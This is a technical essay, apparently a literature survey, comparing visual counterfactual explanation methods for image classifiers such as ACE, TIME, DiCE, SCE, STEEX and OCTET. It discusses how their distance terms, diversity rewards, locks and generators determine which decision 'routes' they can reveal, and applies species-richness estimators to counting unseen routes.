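ACE, the method in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, starts from an adversarial attack, the kind of search that normally ends in an invisible pattern. Jeanneret and colleagues place a filter F in front of the classifier. The filter adds a little noise to the candidate picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it again, which wipes out faint patterns. In the notation used for the general objective, the attack minimises

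D(M(F(x)), y) + λ · d(q, x)

A change affects the classifier only if it remains after filtering, so the attack must alter visible features such as colours and shapes. The classifier's weights don't change. After 50 attack steps, ACE compares the result with the query image and marks the areas that differ most. The diffusion model then redraws those areas, and ACE restores the original pixels everywhere else. Without this second stage, an edit aimed at a smile could also alter the person's hair.

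The distance d can be a sum of absolute differences (ℓ1) or be based on squared differences (ℓ2). The researchers found that ℓ1 gave smaller, more local edits and ℓ2 gave broader ones. The choice of distance can therefore change the explanation, even though it has nothing to do with how the classifier makes its decisions.

*Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) presents TIME, a method that needs neither the classifier's gradient nor a search over pictures. TIME teaches new "words" to Stable Diffusion, a generator that draws pictures from written descriptions. One word captures the general look of the dataset, and another for each class captures what the pictures assigned to that class by the classifier have in common. To explain a picture classified as "stop", TIME converts it part of the way back to noise under a description containing the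 word for "stop". It then removes the noise under the description for "move forward", while steering away from the "stop" description. If the classifier's output doesn't flip, TIME tries again, going further back towards noise or steering harder.

The argument that a search finds only the smallest edit applies only loosely to TIME, because TIME has no distance term to compare one edit with another. It keeps the edited image close to the original by going only part of the way back to noise. The edit changes whatever distinguishes the two classes on average, which may be several things at once.

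### Street scenes in 2023

On portraits, TIME performed nearly as well as the others, with a success rate of 97.1 per cent for smiles. Jeanneret and colleagues then tried it on BDD100K street pictures with a classifier that outputs "move forward" or "stop". They compared it with ACE, DiME and STEEX, the earlier method that keeps a scene's layout fixed. The last column of their results shows similarity to the query image, measured with SimSiam, a network trained without labels to compare pictures. A value of 1 means the pictures match.

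| Method | Success rate (%) | FID | Similarity to query image |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | 99.5 | 58.8 | – |
| DiME | 90.5 | 7.94 | 0.946 |
| ACE (ℓ1) | 99.9 | 1.02 | 0.997 |
| TIME | 81.8 | 51.5 | 0.765 |

The FID column overstates ACE's lead. As Jeanneret and colleagues point out, most pixels in a counterfactual are untouched, so comparing counterfactuals with the original photographs partly compares those photographs with themselves. They therefore also split the set of photographs in half, edited one half and compared the results with the other. On BDD-OIA, the ordinary FID was 13.70 for DiME and 2.09 for ACE, but with the split the figures were 26.06 and 22.13. Much of ACE's apparent realism came from how little it had changed the photographs. Differences in success rate also distort the comparison, because each FID covers only the edits that flipped the output.

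The TIME paper, written by ACE's inventors, reports that on street scenes ACE mainly makes small modifications such as changing the red lights, which is "not inaccurate but is too constrained" to show more of what the classifier has learned. This assessment comes from looking at the edits, without a count of how often each kind of change occurred. Still, it fits the argument that a search takes the route requiring the least change, since ACE has an explicit distance term and a mask that restores everything else.

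ACE's 99.9 per cent success rate is not evidence against this criticism, because the rate would be the same if every edit changed the colour of a light.

TIME failed in the opposite way. It changed most of the scene, as its similarity score of 0.765 reflects. Some of its changes went beyond recolouring, such as adding objects in front of the car to turn "move forward" into "stop", or removing red lights and adding motion blur to turn "stop" into "move forward". But when the whole picture has changed, a viewer can't tell whether the missing red light, the blur or something less noticeable flipped the output. The picture may contain a route among many superfluous changes, and to find it, someone would have to undo the changes one by one and rerun the classifier each time.

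Jeanneret and colleagues concluded that scenes where large objects or several cues together affect the decision "require specific architectures". They mentioned OCTET, which represents a scene as separate objects, as a step toward such architectures. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that two general-purpose designs, ACE and TIME, were unsatisfactory. ACE's edits were too small to reveal much, and TIME's were too spread out to interpret.

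ACE had a related difficulty on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Its success rate at turning pictures of sorrel horses into zebras and the reverse was 47 per cent with ℓ1 and 81 per cent with ℓ2. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the number of factors the classifier relies on. This would fit a decision with several sufficient causes, where a sparse edit removes one and leaves the others in place. But they did not test for this, and the task may also be hard because a horse's coat is a large area to repaint.

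### What the methods of 2026 optimise

Later work has made the edits faster, cleaner and more tightly confined. Three methods published in 2026 come from one group at the Technical University of Denmark. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) keeps DiME's loss but replaces its long inner runs of denoising with a one-step estimate of the clean picture, making it more than 30 times faster. At each step it also finds the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest. For street scenes, it lets only the top 10 per cent change in the noisy picture and the top 5 per cent in the clean one, plus a small margin, and resets all other pixels to the original. On BDD100K, MaskDiME reached a success rate of 100 per cent and an FID of 3.19. ACE has a lower FID there, but MaskDiME did better on a measure of how firmly the edit shifts the classifier's output.

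Five per cent of a 512-by-256 picture is about 6,500 pixels, enough for a pedestrian 50 pixels wide and 130 high if the pixels lie together. The size of the editable area therefore need not exclude new objects, but its position is a bigger obstacle. The mask follows the gradient, which may be weak on an empty patch of crossing even if a finished pedestrian there would change the output. The method also restores whatever lies outside the current mask, so a half-drawn figure would disappear as soon as the mask moved elsewhere.

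*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of that problem. It holds the amount of noise constant, refines the same noisy picture up to 15 times, and keeps every region that the mask has ever selected open to change. At each step, however, it shows changes in only one region, which it finds by taking the pixels with the largest gradient, keeping the largest connected region among them, and widening it slightly. It stops as soon as the target class reaches a probability of 0.85, and returns what Zeng and colleagues call the "earliest sufficient counterfactual". More than 99 per cent of the successful searches stopped within ten refinements.

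*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the three, runs the search on a compressed version of the image. At each step it compares the classifier's push with the direction the generator is already moving, and weakens only the part of the push that opposes that direction. It has no explicit distance term. It stays close to the query image by starting from a partly noised copy and limiting the final edit to one connected region. Every pixel outside that region is copied exactly from the original.

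All three were tested on adding and removing smiles in CelebA-HQ, a set of high-resolution portraits.

MaskDiME had a success rate of 99.4 per cent and an FID of 2.51, compared with 99.9 per cent and 1.98 for FiRe and 99.6 per cent and 2.18 for CLEAR. DiME's FID on the same test was 18.1. FiRe runs about three times as fast as MaskDiME, and CLEAR about two and a half times as fast. The FiRe and CLEAR papers report no results on driving scenes. FiRe's other test was removing pacemakers from chest X-rays, and CLEAR's was changing one ImageNet animal into a similar one.

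These designs are meant to flip the output, keep the picture realistic and leave everything else alone, and the improvements since 2023 have been in how well they do those three things. None of the designs contains a term that rewards finding a second route.

### Whether tighter edits help

Minimal edits are a good choice because a route, by definition, has no unnecessary parts, and an edit with fewer side effects comes closer to showing one. When Zeng and colleagues turned off early stopping in FiRe, the average number of facial attributes that changed rose from 1.22 to 1.42, while the success rate stayed at 99.9 per cent. The extra changes did not help flip the model's output, and they would have misled anyone who took them for causes.

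Small edits also give people something specific to test. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that many of ACE's portrait edits that changed "young" to "old" added a frown. They photographed one person with and without a frown in the same setting, and the classifier's output changed. Other edits suggested that the classifier confused high cheekbones with a smile, and a photograph of an unsmiling person with high cheekbones confirmed it. TIME's redrawn streets would have been unlikely to lead to such a clean experiment.

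Someone refused a loan may need to know only one small change that would reverse the decision. Problems arise when an engineer treats a single counterfactual image as an account of what the classifier depends on.

The tighter limits probably reduce coverage of routes. On the toy street with both a red light and a pedestrian, the only route to Go changes the light above the road and the figure on the crossing. FiRe and CLEAR show changes in one connected region, so neither could display that route unless a single region covered both. A lower λ or a longer search wouldn't help, because the restriction applies however small the penalty on the edit is. This follows from how the two methods build their final pictures, but nobody has yet reported testing it on street scenes.

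The available measurements don't show whether these methods miss routes. Guo and colleagues edited the same portraits five times with different random noise and used LPIPS to measure how much the results differed. The average was 0.2139 for DiME, 0.0395 for MaskDiME and 0.0174 for ACE, so the methods with masks produced much more uniform edits. Guo and colleagues object that irrelevant background changes inflate DiME's figure, and they are right that such changes are not additional routes. But a low score doesn't prove that a method has missed routes, since there may be few ways to add a smile to a portrait. Coverage can't be checked directly because, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the field generally lacks ground-truth annotations for counterfactuals.

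Restricting an edit to one region need not narrow coverage if a person chooses the region, as in the OCTET searches directed at one car and at the road surface. On the toy street with the close car, blocking changes to the brake lights would make the red light the remaining route with the smallest change, at 0.3. Blocking changes to the red light as well would leave the pedestrian, if the search could get past the faint first strokes.

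## Whether asking for several counterfactuals is enough

Blocking one edit after another by hand is a way of asking for a second and a third counterfactual. Many methods automate this and return a set of counterfactuals for one input. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than thirty of these methods and finds little agreement about what makes a set diverse. Some methods spread the counterfactuals far apart, others make them change different features, and a few only vary the balance between goals such as closeness and realism. Varying the balance reveals little about routes. The method in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* (Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues, 2022) produces a portfolio of edited images that weigh plausibility, intensity of change and adversarial power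 differently, but every image could show the same route at a different strength.

The simplest way to get several counterfactuals is to rerun one search from different random starting points. Laugel and colleagues point out that nothing then keeps the results from lying close together. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) saw this happen in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, using COMPAS, a table that describes bail applicants by five features. When they asked for ten counterfactuals per applicant from random restarts, most were duplicates or failed to change the outcome.

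### A reward for distance

Their own method, DiCE, searches for all k counterfactuals at once and adds a reward for the distance between them. It first fills a k-by-k table K, in which the entry for counterfactuals cᵢ and cⱼ is

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The entry is 1 when the two are identical and shrinks as they move apart. DiCE then minimises

(1/k) Σ D(M(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, q) − λ₂ det(K)

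The first two terms are the usual decision loss and distance from the query, averaged over the set. The last is the determinant of K, which is 0 if any two counterfactuals coincide and approaches 1 as they all move apart. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 at d = 0, 0.75 at d = 1 and 0.94 at d = 3.

The toy street with the close car shows what this reward can achieve. The three edits again have distances of 0.2 (brake lights), 0.3 (red light) and 1.5 (pedestrian) from the query image, and each leaves a decision loss of 0.11. They alter separate parts of the picture, so the distance between two edits is the sum of their distances from the query image. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the weights Mothilal and colleagues chose, the totals are as follows.

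| Two edits | Distance between them | Determinant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake lights, twice | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Brake lights; brake lights and a repainted shopfront | 1.0 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Brake lights; red light | 0.5 | 0.56 | −0.32 |
| Brake lights; pedestrian | 1.7 | 0.86 | −0.33 |
| Brake lights; red light and a repainted shopfront | 1.0 | 0.75 | −0.39 |

The reward achieves its main purpose, since giving the same edit twice now has the worst total. But repeating the brake-light edit with an irrelevant shopfront added gives a total close to that of a real second route, and the lowest, and so best, total in the table also includes a shopfront. This happens because the determinant measures distance, and irrelevant changes add distance just as relevant ones do.

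For tabular data, Mothilal and colleagues partly remedy this by taking numerical columns that changed only slightly and restoring their original values after the search, as long as the outcome stays changed. A photograph has no such columns, so someone would first have to divide the edit into changes that can be named.

DiCE was tested on 500 inputs from each of four tables, which covered income, loans, credit and bail. Almost all the counterfactuals it returned were valid and distinct, even when it was asked for ten. On the loan data, their spread in the numerical columns was up to eleven times that of the simpler methods. They were also further from the original input, a trade-off that Mothilal and colleagues regard as unavoidable. None of these tests used images. Methods for tables still use the determinant; for example, *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating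 domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) minimises 1 − det(K).

### A penalty for reusing latent directions

*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to images with a method called DiVE, which is meant to produce counterfactuals that change different attributes. If a smile classifier reacts to sunglasses, a useful set would add sunglasses in one picture and a beard in another, rather than show several brands of sunglasses.

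DiVE encodes the query image as a latent code and searches for n shifts of that code, ε₁ to εₙ. Besides the terms for the decision and for closeness, it minimises

√( Σ cos²(εᵢ, εⱼ) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of different shifts. The cosine is 1 for shifts in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Because of the square, opposite shifts count as reuse too, so a set gains nothing by lengthening the hair in one picture and shortening it in the next.

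The penalty relies on perpendicular latent directions corresponding to different attributes. Rodríguez and colleagues trained their generator to separate attributes, but they acknowledge that it may take several latent numbers to describe all the variations of a smile. Two perpendicular shifts can then both change the smile. They therefore built a second version, which groups latent numbers that jointly affect the classifier's output and lets each counterfactual change only one group.

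Rodríguez and colleagues tested the versions on a classifier of "young" faces from CelebA. They counted a counterfactual as non-trivial if it changed the classifier's output without changing a second network's assessment of the face's age. With the penalty, 43.5 per cent of counterfactuals were non-trivial, and with the groups, 51.1 per cent were. The figure was 5.1 per cent for Progressive Exaggeration, an earlier method that mostly made faces older or younger. This improvement is useful for finding a classifier's hidden biases, but the grouped version still changed 4.6 attributes per picture on average, so it is seldom possible to tell from a single picture which change mattered. Rodríguez and colleagues also concede that one counterfactual per group may leave out important explanations, and suggest asking for more groups or more pictures from each.

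A recent method makes the gap between directions and reasons easy to see. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, approximate the classifier by a linear score w·z, where z is the image's code in a large pretrained network and w is a list of weights. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. To make a counterfactual along a chosen direction v, they add

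−2 (w·z) / (w·v) × v

to the code, which exactly reverses the sign of the score. The formula works for every direction except those exactly perpendicular to w. If the score is 1 and two directions contribute to it with weights of 2 and 0.1, a step of −1 along the first or −20 along the second turns the score into −1. A code with 512 directions could therefore yield 512 "different" counterfactuals, even if the classifier in practice responds to one feature. The step of −20 may also lead to a code from which the generator can't draw a sensible picture.

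Bender and Morik acknowledge that the directions they find without labels are those in which the codes vary most, and that each one may not be a concept a person would recognise. On a synthetic test with grey squares, 17.5 per cent of their edits changed the outputs of both the classifier and a separately trained copy.

### Locks on earlier changes

*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with a rule that later counterfactuals cannot repeat earlier changes. Its method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), first trains a smoother copy of the classifier, whose gradient is less prone to lead into faint patterns. It then searches with a diffusion model and keeps the edit small by undoing unneeded changes at every step. Once it has found a counterfactual, it blocks those changes, and the next search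 may only move in directions that differ from them. In the paper's example, a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background. If the first counterfactual removes the bow tie, the second has to keep the bow tie and removes the hat instead.

To measure diversity, Bender and colleagues generate two counterfactuals per image and use another network to estimate how much each one changed a list of attributes. The score is 100 times one minus the cosine between the two lists of changes. On the synthetic squares, SCE scored 95.5 with the lock and 7.4 when they replaced it with random variation. The lock made much less difference to repairing the classifier, which had learned to classify images by the background instead of the square. Retraining with the counterfactuals removed 93.4 per cent of the errors with the lock and 89.9 per cent without it. This classifier had one planted fault,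 so a single good counterfactual could reveal it.

*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) adapts the method to large ready-made generators such as Stable Diffusion 3, so no new generator has to be trained for each dataset. It keeps a map of everything earlier counterfactuals changed and blocks those regions in the next search. The paper's comparison includes FastDiME, a faster variant of DiME, and gives these diversity scores.

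| What the classifier detects | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE | SCE-LITE-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 47.3 | 51.7 | 39.9 | 74.6 | 62.4 |
| Smile | 19.3 | 43.5 | 39.2 | 74.2 | 50.8 |
| Blond hair, with training data that tied it to gender | 43.2 | 38.5 | 42.6 | 45.6 | 35.8 |
| Tumour tissue, with training data that tied it to the hospital | 5.7 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 32.2 | 38.9 |

According to Zeid and Bender, the scores in the last two rows are lower because the classifiers rely on a few dominant features when the training data contain a strong shortcut. That is plausible, but a method that overlooked existing ways to change the output would also get a low score. The images are portraits and microscope slides, so the results don't show how well the locks would work in a street scene with dozens of objects.

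With the lock, SCE typically found only one or two counterfactuals per image. Bender and colleagues take this to mean that few distinct ones exist, but the lock may be why SCE found so few. On the toy street with a red light and a close car with its brake lights on, both routes to Go turn the light green, and they differ only in what they change about the car. If the first counterfactual shows a green light and a distant car, the lock then keeps the light red, and no edit can produce Go. The search stops after one counterfactual, although a second route exists.

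By the duality between reasons and routes, every route must change at least one factor in every reason. A strict lock returns only routes that share no factor, so each one must change a different factor in the smallest reason. It therefore can't return more routes than that reason has factors. For example, a street with ten separate two-part reasons to stop has 1,024 routes to Go, but a strict lock can return at most two of them.

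After finding a route, one can avoid this by running a separate search for each factor in it, with only that factor locked. In the example, locking the light finds nothing, but locking the car's distance leads to the route with the brake lights. If each search reliably finds a route whenever one remains, and the branching continues until every search fails, this procedure finds every route. However, it needs many more searches, and it needs named factors to lock, whereas SCE-LITE-HQ locks regions of the picture.

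### Different pictures and different routes

A numerical score can overstate or understate how many routes a set of counterfactuals covers, because that depends on what the pictures show. Two edits that put a pedestrian on the crossing, one in a red coat on the left and one in a blue coat on the right, differ in thousands of pixels but show the same route. Switching on the brake lights and turning the traffic light red are different routes, but the two edited pictures may differ in only a few dozen pixels.

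The LPIPS comparison of five runs has this weakness, because irrelevant background changes can raise the score. When Jeanneret and colleagues introduced the comparison along with DiME, DiME scored 0.213, while DiVE scored 0.044 and its grouped version 0.086, even though DiVE penalizes similar results and DiME relies on chance alone. They also counted failed edits, because they wanted to see how widely each method explores, but a picture that fails to flip the output doesn't show a way to change it.

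The attribute-based score comes closer to measuring whether edits show different routes, but unneeded changes still distort it. Suppose two edits both turn a red light green, which is enough to produce Go. One also repaints a shopfront and the other clears the sky, each by 1.5 times as much as the light changed. These edits show only one route but score 69. The two genuine routes in the street with the close car score only 50, because both change the light and each adds a different change of the same size. DiVE's penalty has the same flaw because it also treats a shared change as repetition.

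Zeid and Bender's own comparison shows that diversity can rise for the wrong reason. When they steered the search on the blond-hair classifier with the original classifier's gradient instead of its smoothed copy's, diversity rose from 62.4 to 75.5, but the share of flips that also worked on the smoothed copy fell from 86.7 to 44.4 per cent. More than half of the flips in the more diverse set probably depended on quirks of one network rather than on anything a person could name.

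Mothilal and colleagues tested how well a set of counterfactuals predicts the classifier's output. Using only the query and its counterfactuals, they gave each new point nearby the label of the closest example. These labels matched the classifier's about as well as those from LIME, which fits a simple model to 5,000 samples around the input. This is a better test of an explanation than measuring how far apart its counterfactuals are. But a rare combination of factors affects few of the nearby points, so a set could score well while omitting the counterfactual a safety engineer most needs.

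*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (October 2026) sets a standard close to full coverage. If a decision depends on q directions, the standard requires q counterfactuals, each of which isolates one direction. However, the paper's diversity score compares only two counterfactuals, so it can't show whether others are missing. The standard also leaves out ways to change the output that require several directions at once.

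Searching once for each named concept makes the differences between counterfactuals meaningful from the start. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) does this for a classifier that sorts photographs into private and public. It uses a list of concepts written in ordinary language for each image, so the search can find only concepts that are on the list. It also checks whether different images get the same few explanations, which would expose a method that always recolours the traffic light.

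### How many samples a rare route takes

Even if a method can show every route and someone identifies each one correctly, a rare route may take a long time to appear. Suppose random restarts on the toy street produce the brake lights with probability 0.85, the red light with probability 0.14 and the pedestrian with probability 0.01. These figures are invented, but one would expect a search that favours small edits to produce a lopsided distribution.

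The probability that twenty independent samples all miss the pedestrian is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the pedestrian at least once, the number of samples n must satisfy

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95

which first holds at n = 299. In general, a route of small probability p takes about 3/p samples, so one with a probability of 0.001 takes about 3,000.

On the synthetic squares, Bender and Morik measured about 0.02 counterfactuals per second for DiME, ACE and SCE, and about 64 for their own method. At those rates, 299 samples take roughly four hours with any of the first three methods and less than five seconds with theirs. Diversity rewards can reduce the number of samples needed if they make rare routes more likely. Raising the pedestrian's probability from 0.01 to 0.2 would cut the number from 299 to 14, but none of the diversity scores measures that probability.

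### Estimating the routes nobody has seen

A tester who doesn't know the probabilities can still learn something from how often each route has appeared. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species from a limited number of catches. Two of their estimators also apply to routes, based on a short mathematical derivation rather than an experiment on counterfactuals.

Let pᵣ be the probability that one sample shows route r, and let f₁ be the number of routes that have appeared exactly once in n independent samples. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, says that the next sample will show a new route with a probability of about f₁/n. Route r is still unseen after n samples with probability (1 − pᵣ)ⁿ, so the expected probability of a new route next time is

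Σ pᵣ (1 − pᵣ)ⁿ

Route r appears exactly once with probability n pᵣ (1 − pᵣ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all routes and dividing by n gives the expected value of f₁/n:

Σ pᵣ (1 − pᵣ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two sums differ only by one in the exponent, which hardly matters when n is large.

Anne Chao's 1984 formula estimates that at least f₁²/(2f₂) routes remain unseen, where f₁ is the number of routes that have appeared exactly once and f₂ is the number that have appeared exactly twice. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which links the expected numbers of routes seen never, once and twice. The estimate is a lower bound because any number of very rare routes could exist without affecting the counts.

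Suppose 40 successful edits of a street scene reveal eight routes, which appear 24, 8, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 times. Four routes appear once (f₁ = 4) and two appear twice (f₂ = 2). The next edit then has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing a new route, and at least four more routes probably exist, so there is good reason to continue past eight.

A small sample can still suggest that every route has been found when one is missing. Twenty edits on the toy street might well show the brake lights 17 times and the red light three times. Because no route appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate for unseen routes is zero, even though the pedestrian was never sampled. Twenty samples support only a weaker conclusion, that a particular route that never appeared probably has a probability below about 14 per cent, because a more likely route would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of appearing.

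The estimates also require independent samples. SCE and SCE-LITE-HQ prevent repetition, so nearly every route they find appears once, and f₁ then reflects the lock rather than how many routes remain. A tester would need random restarts for the estimate, even if locked searches are better at finding routes.

Drawing more samples can't reveal a route that the method has zero probability of producing. Suppose two classifiers agree on everything except that one stops for pedestrians and the other ignores them, and the method never draws a pedestrian. It will produce the same pictures for both classifiers, with the same frequencies. Any estimate computed from those pictures will also be the same for both, even though one classifier has a route that the other lacks. A Good–Turing estimate would be correct that the next sample will show nothing new, but that doesn't mean the classifier has no other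 routes. A second method can reveal the missing route by drawing a pedestrian, unless its generator can't draw one either.

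## How the image generator decides which changes can be found

If a generator can't draw pedestrians, no counterfactual made with it will contain one. However long the search runs, it can find a way to change the model's output only if some latent code it is allowed to use produces an image with the relevant factors changed.

Some generators fail obviously. Jacob and colleagues tried two earlier methods on the street scenes of BDD100K. DiVE's generator redrew the streets as almost uniform grey, which left no scene to explain. Progressive Exaggeration blurred the streets and lost important details. Its FID was 141.6, more than twice that of their own method, STEEX. If a generator blurs a traffic light beyond recognition, its explanations can't show that the light's colour affected the model's output.

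The limits of a generator that draws convincing streets are harder to notice, because each picture looks like a complete answer.

### STEEX and the fixed layout

STEEX first runs a segmentation network, which produces a map of the scene's layout by assigning every pixel to one of 20 classes such as road, car or tree. An encoder then condenses the appearance of each class into a style code, with one code for all the road in the picture, one for all the cars, and so on. The generator draws the picture from the map and the codes. The search changes only the codes and keeps the map fixed.

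A car can therefore get a new colour or lit brake lights, but it can't move, grow or disappear. A pedestrian can't appear on an empty crossing, because the map has no pixels for one. On the toy street with the close car, STEEX could show the brake lights and the red light but not the pedestrian. If a real classifier outputs "stop" because the car ahead is close, STEEX can't show that the distance mattered.

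STEEX changes style but does not move, add or remove objects, which Jacob and colleagues left to future work. Style changes alone still flipped the output more than 99.5 per cent of the time for each of the five classifiers they tested.

STEEX also uses a single code for all the cars in a scene, as it does for every class, so it can't restyle the car ahead independently of the car in the next lane. Zemni and colleagues found that it tends to change the look of a whole class even when only one object matters to the classifier. This makes some of its results hard to interpret. In one street scene, STEEX changed the brake lights of the car ahead more than those of a car to the side, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to rely mostly on the car in front. But the search couldn't control the two cars separately, so the difference could also come from how the generator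 draws cars in different positions.

STEEX measures distance as the sum of squared changes to the codes, which favours spreading an edit over several classes. Suppose that flipping the output requires a total effect of 3, and that each unit of change to the traffic-light code contributes 3, while each unit of change to the car code contributes 1. Changing the light alone takes one unit, for a squared distance of 1. Changing the light by 0.9 and the cars by 0.3 has the same total effect, but the squared distance is only 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The search would therefore change both, although changing the light is enough. With absolute differences, the distance would be 1 for the light alone and 1.2 for the mixture, so the search would change only the light.

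STEEX gives an example of this. To turn "stop" into "move forward", it made a traffic light green and switched off a car's brake lights, so it was unclear whether both changes were necessary. Jacob and colleagues then repeated the search, allowing only the traffic-light code to change. The output still flipped, even though a stopped car blocked the way. The green light was therefore enough by itself, a possible safety problem that the first image obscured.

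### OCTET and its forty blobs

To let objects move, Zemni and colleagues built OCTET on BlobGAN, an existing generator that draws a scene from a set of ellipses, or blobs. Each blob has five spatial numbers: two for the position of its centre and one each for its size, proportions and rotation. It also has a style vector, a list of numbers for its appearance. The generator places the blobs on an empty canvas and turns it into a realistic picture. Its training doesn't use labels for objects or their locations, but most blobs still come to represent particular parts of a scene.

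The original BlobGAN drew rooms with 10 blobs. Zemni and colleagues used 40 for streets, and training took 17 days on one graphics processor. Even with 40, some blobs have to represent the road, and several small objects in a crowded street may have to share one.

Write φₖ for the spatial numbers of blob k and ψₖ for its style vector, with a superscript 0 for their values in the query image. OCTET's distance is

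d(z₀, z) = Σₖ ( ‖φₖ − φₖ⁰‖₁ + ‖ψₖ − ψₖ⁰‖₁ )

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences and k runs over the 40 blobs. Shifting one car by 0.4 counts the same as shifting four cars by 0.1 each, so the search gains nothing by spreading the edit around. Position and style have separate terms, so a car can move without changing colour. Zemni and colleagues left out any pixel-by-pixel distance because it would heavily penalise moving objects.

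Moving a car changes thousands of pixels but only two of the numbers that describe its blob. The same search on the same photograph could therefore recolour a light if it measures distance in pixels, but move a car if it measures distance in blob numbers.

OCTET can search over spatial numbers, style vectors or both. When it searched over both, it found that the distance to the car in front affected the "move forward" and "stop" decisions. When it searched over styles alone, it found that brake lights also affected those decisions. Each search found a factor that the other did not, and STEEX could have found only the brake lights.

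Restricting the search can also make it miss a way to change the output that combines the two kinds of change. On the toy street with a red light and a close car with its brake lights on, one way to get Go is to turn the light green and move the car away. A search over positions can move the car but can't recolour the light. It fails unless it shrinks the light out of sight, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the car's distance has no influence.

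A user can also target one object by letting only its blob change. To find the right blob, Zemni and colleagues removed each one from 200 generated scenes and used a segmentation network to count how many pixels of each class vanished. Six blobs very probably stood for cars. The researchers plotted where these blobs usually appeared across 10,000 scenes and found that blob 30 was a car in the middle of the picture and blob 35 was a car on the right.

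In one photograph, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the classifier did not output "stop". Zemni and colleagues targeted that car and found that the output would have been "stop" if the car had been closer and its brake lights more distinct. They then targeted car blobs that were absent from the photograph, and a second vehicle with its brake lights on also produced "stop". They call this unexpected and suggest investigating the classifier further. The picture doesn't show whether the classifier adds up brake lights across cars or responds to something else about the extra vehicle.

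### When the redrawn street is a different street

Anything that OCTET loses during inversion is missing from the later search. An encoder first guesses the blobs, and OCTET then adjusts them to reduce four quantities: the LPIPS distance from the photograph, the difference in pixels, the difference in the classifier's internal features, and the distance from the encoder's guess. Inversion takes about 24 of the roughly 28 seconds needed for one explanation.

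Zemni and colleagues left out one term at a time and measured how often the classifier gave the redrawn picture the same output as the photograph.

| Inversion | Same output as the photograph (%) | LPIPS distance from the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 91.3 | 0.423 |
| Without LPIPS | 92.8 | 0.562 |
| Without pixel difference | 91.4 | 0.427 |
| Without the classifier's features | 73.0 | 0.415 |
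| Without the encoder's guess | 91.3 | 0.418 |

Without the feature term, the redrawn pictures were slightly closer to the photographs by LPIPS, but the classifier gave more than a quarter of them a different output from the original. A redrawn picture can therefore be close to the photograph by this measure and still lose what the classifier relied on. Even with all four terms, redrawing changed the output for about one picture in eleven before the search for a counterfactual had begun.

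Zemni and colleagues point out that neither the target class nor the classifier being explained guides such a change, so it makes the explanation less reliable. If the redrawn image already has the target output, the search may hardly need to edit it. The changes a user sees will then mostly be accidents of redrawing, but the result still counts towards the success rate.

An unchanged output also does not prove that the redrawing is faithful. Without the term for the encoder's guess, some objects vanished, especially grey cars that blended into the road, but the share of preserved outputs stayed at 91.3 per cent. Suppose the toy street has a red light and a pedestrian, and the redrawing loses the red light. The output would still be Stop because of the pedestrian, and the search could then reach Go by removing only the pedestrian. Someone comparing the counterfactual with the redrawing would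 conclude that this one change was enough, although the light in the real photograph has to change as well.

Comparing the counterfactual with the photograph avoids that mistake but includes every other flaw of the redrawing. Zemni and colleagues say that inversion is the main reason OCTET's edits sometimes look scattered. When they started from generated streets, which need no inversion, the changes were satisfactorily sparse. STEEX also loses quality in the redrawing. On BDD100K, its redrawn streets had an FID of 56.3 and its counterfactuals 58.8, so most of the loss in realism came before the search. Jacob and colleagues describe the quality of the redrawing as a kind of upper bound on the quality of the explanation. Methods such as ACE largely avoid this loss by copying every pixel outside the edited area from the photograph.

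### Changes that are rare in the training photographs

A generator may also suppress a change because its training photographs rarely contained it. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes C-VCE, a diffusion model with a built-in layer of named attributes. A user switches an attribute such as "smiling" on or off, and the model redraws the portrait to match. For smiles, 97.9 per cent of edits changed an external classifier's output as intended.

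The researchers then tried to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in the CelebA portraits used to train the generator. Only 1.3 per cent of C-VCE's edits changed the output, compared with 74.8 per cent for L-DVCE, an earlier diffusion method whose edits looked pasted on. Oueslati and colleagues see the low figure as a strength of C-VCE because the portraits stay plausible. But someone who wants to know what the classifier responds to would miss something by relying on C-VCE alone. L-DVCE's results suggest that adding facial hair to these portraits often flips the output, although visible defects in the pictures may have caused some of those flips.

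Correlations in the training data can also add changes. When the researchers used C-VCE to make a portrait male, it kept the long hair, because CelebA contains men with long hair, but removed the make-up. That edit reflects which attributes occur together in the photographs and doesn't show that the classifier needed the make-up removed.

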